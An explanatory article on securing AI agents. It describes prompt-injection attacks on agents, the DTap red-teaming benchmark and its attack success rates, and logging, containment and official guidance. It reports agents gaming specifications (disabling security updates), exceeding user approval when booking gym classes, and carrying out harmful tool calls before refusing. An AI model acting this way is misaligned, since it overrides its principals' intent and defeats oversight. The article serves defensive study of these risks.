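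Software can prevent SQL injection, whatever a visitor types, by keeping database commands separate from the visitor's text. A language model can't separate instructions from data in this way, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can train a model to favour its instructions, or they can mark which passages are data, but David C sees this as adding a distinction to a technology that doesn't have one. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

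IBM's attack on the coding assistant fits both views. It needed four failures in a row:

| Failure | Kind of weakness | Known remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a bug report redirected the model | Instructions mixed with data | None that works for every wording |
| Permitted commands could start other programs | Incomplete filter | Narrow tools instead of a shell |
| The server could connect to the testers' machine | Missing network limits | A short list of approved addresses |
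| The server could open other customers' code | Excessive permissions | Separate storage and accounts |

Security teams have dealt with the last three for decades, and fixing any one of them would have reduced the damage, even though the model would have been just as easy to deceive. Eykholt and colleagues are therefore right about most of what turned a misleading bug report into a serious breach, and David C is right about how the attack began. However, Eykholt and colleagues give no number for "many" and studied only two products in depth. David C argues from how current models work rather than from measurements, so a different kind of model could prove him wrong.

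David C also suggests treating a model as a confused deputy, an old idea in security that describes the agent that let a warehouse clerk use its maker's permissions. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check whose request it is carrying out. He calls a model "inherently confusable" because no such fix works reliably inside it. A company should therefore limit what a deceived model can do, and look for another solution if it can't accept the remaining risk.

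He recommends that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, a simple rule that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While the invoice agent reads a supplier's email, it would have access only to what both the supplier's permissions and its own scope allow, written as permissions(supplier) ∩ scope(agent). Because the supplier may see only its own invoices, the agent would not be able to see other suppliers' invoices while reading that email.

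### Specifying the job

Suppose the pump company also has an ordinary program that reminds late-paying customers. Its specification might require a letter when an invoice is 30 days overdue and the customer hasn't disputed it, and a tester can check each condition. But the invoice agent's instructions are to help suppliers with payment questions, and nobody has listed every kind of help the company would object to.

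An agent can create a security problem without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other government agencies, gives the example of an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible, which might switch off security updates because they require restarts. Researchers call this specification gaming, where an agent meets the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

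The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), citing ABC News, describes a milder case in Australia in August, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't put them back. The user had wanted a place in a class but hadn't explicitly approved either step. The gym's booking system could have prevented both by enforcing the booking window and letting customers remove only themselves, which is ordinary access control.

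Ordinary input checks still work for the values an agent passes to its tools. The invoice tool should reject an invoice number that contains anything except digits, whoever supplied it. Emails are harder to check, because a well-formed English sentence may be the attack. David C warns against relying on filters that block known phrases.

### What 300 clean tests show

A developer can test the reminder program once to find out whether it follows a rule, but has to test the invoice agent repeatedly to estimate how often it does.

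Suppose she sends it 300 test emails and it handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence, she sets this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1 per cent

A perfect score is therefore compatible with about 1,000 failures in 100,000 similar requests. At 100 emails per working day, the invoice agent would receive 100,000 in about four years. Dividing three by the number of trials without a failure gives roughly the highest failure rate compatible with that result. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, she would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. To show that it is below one in 100,000, she would need about 300,000.

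The calculation also assumes that every trial adds new information. If her 300 emails are ten messages, each in 30 slightly different wordings, and all versions of a message succeed or fail together, she has effectively run ten trials, and the upper limit is about 26 per cent.

An attacker breaks the bound even when the trials are independent, because it applies only to requests drawn from the same mix as the test. Let q(x) be the share of emails with wording x and f(x) the chance that the agent fails on that wording. The overall failure rate is the sum over all wordings:

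failure rate = Σ q(x) × f(x)

Suppose an agent fails 90 per cent of the time when an email contains one strange wording, and never fails otherwise. If that wording appears in one ordinary email in 100,000, the overall failure rate is 0.0009 per cent, and a test of 300 random emails has a 99.7 per cent chance of missing it. An attacker who finds the wording will use it in every email, so the failure rate on the attacker's emails will be 90 per cent. The developer's test gave an accurate estimate for ordinary suppliers' emails, but it couldn't show how hard the wording is to find.

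She should still run the 300 trials, because they show how often the agent makes mistakes with honest suppliers. To defend against attackers, she also needs people or programs that search for wordings that make the agent fail, and permissions that limit the damage when one is found. Tests of those permissions are as conclusive as they are for traditional software.

### Thousands of simulated attacks

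In red-teaming, people or programs test a system by attacking it. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest red-teaming efforts for agents. The researchers built working copies of more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal, Slack and Salesforce, where an agent could send a payment or delete a file without harming anyone. Seventeen specialists spent about 16,000 hours on the project over 20 months. Several of the researchers are affiliated with Virtue AI, a company that sells AI security.

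An automated attacker received a harmful goal, such as making an unauthorised payment, and chose whether to plant text in the user's request, a tool description, a skill (a package of instructions for the agent) or content in the simulated services. After each attempt, a program checked whether the harm had occurred, for example whether the money had moved. If the attack had failed, the attacker received feedback and tried again, up to ten times.

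The resulting benchmark has 2,806 ordinary tasks and 3,876 attacks. In 1,998 of the attacks, an outsider manipulates an agent that is working for an honest user. In the other 1,878, the user is the attacker.

| Agent software and model | Outsider's attacks that succeeded | User's attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |
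| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |

These percentages don't predict how often an attack on a real company would succeed. The rates are inflated because the benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked on another agent, which used GPT-5.1. But the researchers replayed the attacks unchanged against every agent, so an attacker who studied one agent closely might do better. Several of the models are also older than Claude Opus 5, so current products may resist more attacks.

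When Chen and colleagues gave the agents the harmful goals directly, without the optimised attacks, almost all of them refused. A company that tested only with direct requests would have concluded that its agent was safe.

The software around the model also made a large difference. With GPT-5.2, switching from OpenAI's software to OpenClaw reduced successful attacks from outsiders by about a quarter and from users by about a third, while lowering the completion rate for ordinary tasks by only two percentage points. Chen and colleagues often saw agents built with OpenAI's or Google's software carry out a harmful action and then refuse to do it. They suspect that this software requests several tool calls at once, so the model can't reconsider between them. A reviewer who read only the final refusal would have marked the test as passed, so the pump company's tests should check the finance system's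 records as well as the agent's reply.

A low attack success rate can also mean that an agent is bad at completing tasks. Outsiders' attacks succeeded less often against GPT-OSS-120B than against most others, but it completed only 36.2 per cent of ordinary tasks and often failed to finish the malicious ones too. The paper's summary calls Claude Code the most robust agent, although outsiders' attacks succeeded less often against OpenClaw with GPT-5.5.

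### A new model in the same agent

Updating an ordinary package usually changes a known part of a program, and the maintainers list the changes, but a new model can change how an agent handles every email. Model providers often offer a general name that points to the current version, along with fixed versions that they eventually retire. If the developer uses the general name, the agent's behaviour may change even though nobody at the pump company touched it. A fixed version lets her choose when to change models, but only until the provider retires it.

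A model that is safer overall can be less safe for a particular job. Chen and colleagues found that replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw cut outside attackers' overall success rate from 35.6 to 17.7 per cent, but raised it from 26.1 to 42.4 per cent in office workflows. The newer model also completed more ordinary office tasks, 88.1 per cent against 61.0, so it may simply be better at finishing any task, including an attacker's. If the pump company had relied on the overall score, it might have installed a model that was more dangerous for its agent's work.

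Before the change, the developer should therefore repeat these tests:

- ordinary requests, including the ones where the agent should decline or pass the email to a person;
- the choice of tools and the values passed to them, since a new model may call a tool more often or in a different order;
- known injections, along with fresh attacks aimed at the new model;
- any filter or alarm that she adjusted to the old model's habits;
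- cost and the number of steps, because a more persistent model may keep trying after a refusal.

The finance system's permission checks don't depend on the model. A quick run of the existing tests is enough for them.

She could first have the new version write drafts that nobody sends and compare them with the current agent's replies. The agencies behind the Australian guidance recommend increasing an agent's access and independence in stages, so the new version might then handle twenty suppliers before it handles four hundred. They also recommend keeping a way to return to a version known to behave well. The company can restore earlier instructions and tools from its repository, but it can't restore a model the provider has retired. In that case the accounts staff would have to answer suppliers themselves, so they need to remember how.

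A new harness, an edited tool description or a new document among the knowledge sources can also alter what the agent does, so these changes call for the same care. The company should record all of these together as one version of the agent, or it won't know what changed before an incident.

### What ordinary monitoring missed

An ordinary application offers a fixed set of functions, but the coding assistant in IBM's test wrote and ran new commands in response to text from strangers. The team behind it had assumed that its cloud systems were secure enough because other applications had run there safely. Those systems had logs and alarms for unusual behaviour, but the alarms detected suspicious connections from outside, so commands from a trusted internal service did not trigger them.

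Eykholt and colleagues compare such an agent to an insider whom an outsider can control. The usual logs could show that a program had opened a file, but the agent's own steps (what it read, what it decided and what results it got back) weren't always recorded. An investigator might therefore see the theft without knowing which bug report had caused it.

Suppose a supplier phones the pump company because a rival has quoted the supplier's prices. The investigator has to rely on what the company saved at the time. With an ordinary program, she might send the suspicious email again to see what happens, but an agent's model may respond differently or no longer exist.

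| Record | What the investigator can learn |
|---|---|
| The original email and attachments | Who supplied the text, including parts that a mail program hides |
| The full text sent to the model at each step | What the agent had read before it acted |
| Versions of the model, harness, instructions and tool descriptions | Whether something had changed shortly before |
| Every requested tool call and its values, including failed calls | What the model tried to do, and any earlier practice by the attacker |
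| The account used and the event that started the task | Whose permissions the agent was using |
| Each tool's result and the record's previous value | Which data left the company, and what to restore |
| Decisions by automatic checks and by people | Whether a control failed or someone approved the action |
| Changes to memory, settings and permissions | Whether the attacker left something behind |

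David C considers failed calls especially useful, because attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works. Ten refused requests for other suppliers' invoices in one afternoon would be a good reason to suspend a sender. The model's explanation of its own action is weaker evidence. Injected text may have shaped it, so the investigator should check it against the tool calls.

These records become large and repetitive, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners identify as a problem. The company could keep tool calls and version numbers for years and the full text for a few months, with bank details removed. The agencies also advise preventing an agent from writing to its own logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them.

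Some attacks don't stand out even in complete logs. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker uses a purchasing agent with excessive permissions to approve payments, and the records look legitimate because the agent had that authority. If an injected email makes the invoice agent look up one extra invoice, that call may look like hundreds of legitimate ones, and nobody has a reliable way to detect it from the call alone.

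### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) urged organisations to have ways of interrupting or halting agents, and to make their actions reversible where necessary. Telling the agent to stop isn't a safe way to halt it, since that only adds another instruction for a model that may be following someone else's. The pump company should act on the systems around it, roughly in this order:

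1. An administrator blocks the agent's accounts in the finance and mail systems. Blocking them there matters because an access token may keep working until it expires.
2. The administrator turns off the trigger, so that new emails wait in the mailbox for staff to answer.
3. The administrator ends any tasks still running, including those of other agents that the invoice agent has called.
4. The investigator copies the logs, memory and settings before anyone cleans up.
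5. Staff remove the attacker's text from the mailbox, the agent's memory and its knowledge sources. Otherwise the agent could read it again after a restart.
6. Accounts staff correct the changed records and contact anyone who received wrong or confidential information.
7. The agent returns with fewer permissions, and a person approves its replies for a while.

Steps 1 to 4 are similar to how an IT department would handle a hacked server. Step 5 differs because the harmful item may be an ordinary-looking email that no virus scanner would flag.

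Whether the damage can be undone depends on what the agent did. If it changed a supplier's address, the company can restore the old address from the log. That is better than restoring last night's backup of the whole finance system, which would also erase every genuine entry made since. Nobody can reliably recall an email after it reaches another company, and a bank may be unable to recover a payment.

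Safeguards against an agent's harmful actions are easier to plan before anything happens. The mail system could hold the agent's replies for ten minutes, and the finance system could delay a new bank account number until the next working day. The Australian guidance recommends sorting an agent's actions by their likely harm and how easily they can be reversed, then requiring human approval for the most harmful and hardest to reverse. It also says that the designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, and that the agent never should.

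### Who accepts the remaining risk?

When the reminder program has a flaw, the company that wrote it normally supplies a fix and the pump company installs it. The same arrangement works for flaws in Copilot Studio or Langflow, though attackers can exploit a flaw before a monthly update arrives. It works less well when prompt injection deceives the model, because there may be no fix to install. David C advises companies to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and to manage it as a risk that never fully goes away.

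Someone at the pump company therefore has to decide how much of that risk is acceptable. David C suggests judging it by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. The finance director can probably sign off quickly if the worst result is that a supplier learns its own payment date early, but she should ask for stricter tools first if the attacker could change a bank account.

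Eykholt and colleagues say that developers now often leave security to the model, by giving it vague instructions, or to users who can't judge the risk. They would prefer ready-made protections, such as a secure sandbox that a developer can add with one call. The government agencies want organisations to state in their policies who owns the risk and who is legally accountable. They acknowledge that this is difficult when several agents contribute to one mistake, since each may have done only a small part of the work. An internal policy also can't settle whether the model's provider, the platform or the customer pays for a loss, which for now depends on contracts and on laws that mostly predate agents.

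### What official guidance adds

A company that asks for rules on securing agents is likely to hear about four publications. None creates a new legal duty for private companies, and one is mostly unwritten.

| Guidance | Status in December 2026 | What it adds to ordinary software practice |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-218A | Final since July 2024 | Secure development of AI models |
| NIST control overlays for AI | In preparation; none for agents yet | Planned sets of security controls for particular uses of AI |
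| Joint guidance of six agencies | Published May 2026 | Advice on designing, deploying and running agents |
| OWASP's list for agentic applications | Edition for 2026 | A shared list of common risks |

The Secure Software Development Framework from NIST, the US government's standards institute, gives developers general advice on matters such as protecting source code and responding to vulnerabilities. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* describes SP 800-218A, final since 26 July 2024, as a supplement with practices specific to AI models. The Printer Working Group's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a summary by an industry body, notes that SP 800-218A covers training data, tuning, evaluation and building a model into other software, but excludes deployment and operation. The pump company could use it while tuning its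 model on supplier emails, but it would offer little help if the deployed agent sent out the wrong invoice.

NIST is also revising the general framework and published a draft of *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) on 17 December 2025. A NIST presentation lists two additions, on improving security processes over time and on delivering reliable updates, and gives 31 March 2026 as the target for the final version. In May, NIST's project page still listed version 1.1 as final, and it is unclear whether version 1.2 has come out since.

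The overlays would be closer to what the pump company needs. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a complete set of security controls adapted to a particular use. NIST plans overlays for single agents and for groups of agents, based on SP 800-53, its catalogue of controls. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, NIST has so far released a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, and the agent overlays are still proposals. US federal agencies must apply controls from SP 800-53 to their own systems, so the overlays may eventually affect how those agencies secure agents. According to the same page, an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and NIST renamed the project to comply.

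The joint guidance offers the most to a company that already runs an agent. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies advise companies to manage agents within their existing security programmes. They also recommend steps that older software rules have little reason to include, such as checking tool descriptions for persuasive wording, watching for changes in an agent's goals and making the agent stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. They present this as general advice and accept no liability. They also warn that current tests of agents can miss critical problems, which is consistent with the calculation for the 300 emails.

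OWASP is a non-profit known for its lists of common flaws in web applications. Its older list for language models puts prompt injection first. The agencies point out that existing frameworks of this kind focus on the model and may miss attacks that only affect agents. OWASP's separate list for agentic applications covers more of these, including hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities, poisoned memory and failures that spread between agents. A team planning an agent can check how each risk on the list applies. Using the list is voluntary, and completing it doesn't show that an agent is secure.

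The joint guidance is advice, but a large customer could make it an obligation by writing it into its contract with the pump company, and an insurer could ask about it after a loss. Existing laws on personal data also apply to a leaked record, whether an employee, an ordinary program or an agent sent it.

The agencies' most restrictive recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. An invoice agent with access to four hundred suppliers' bank details doesn't meet that description, though one that can read only payment dates comes much closer. The agencies also suggest considering simpler solutions before using an agent. For example, the pump company could show each supplier its payment dates on a web page with a login, which might stop most of the emails.
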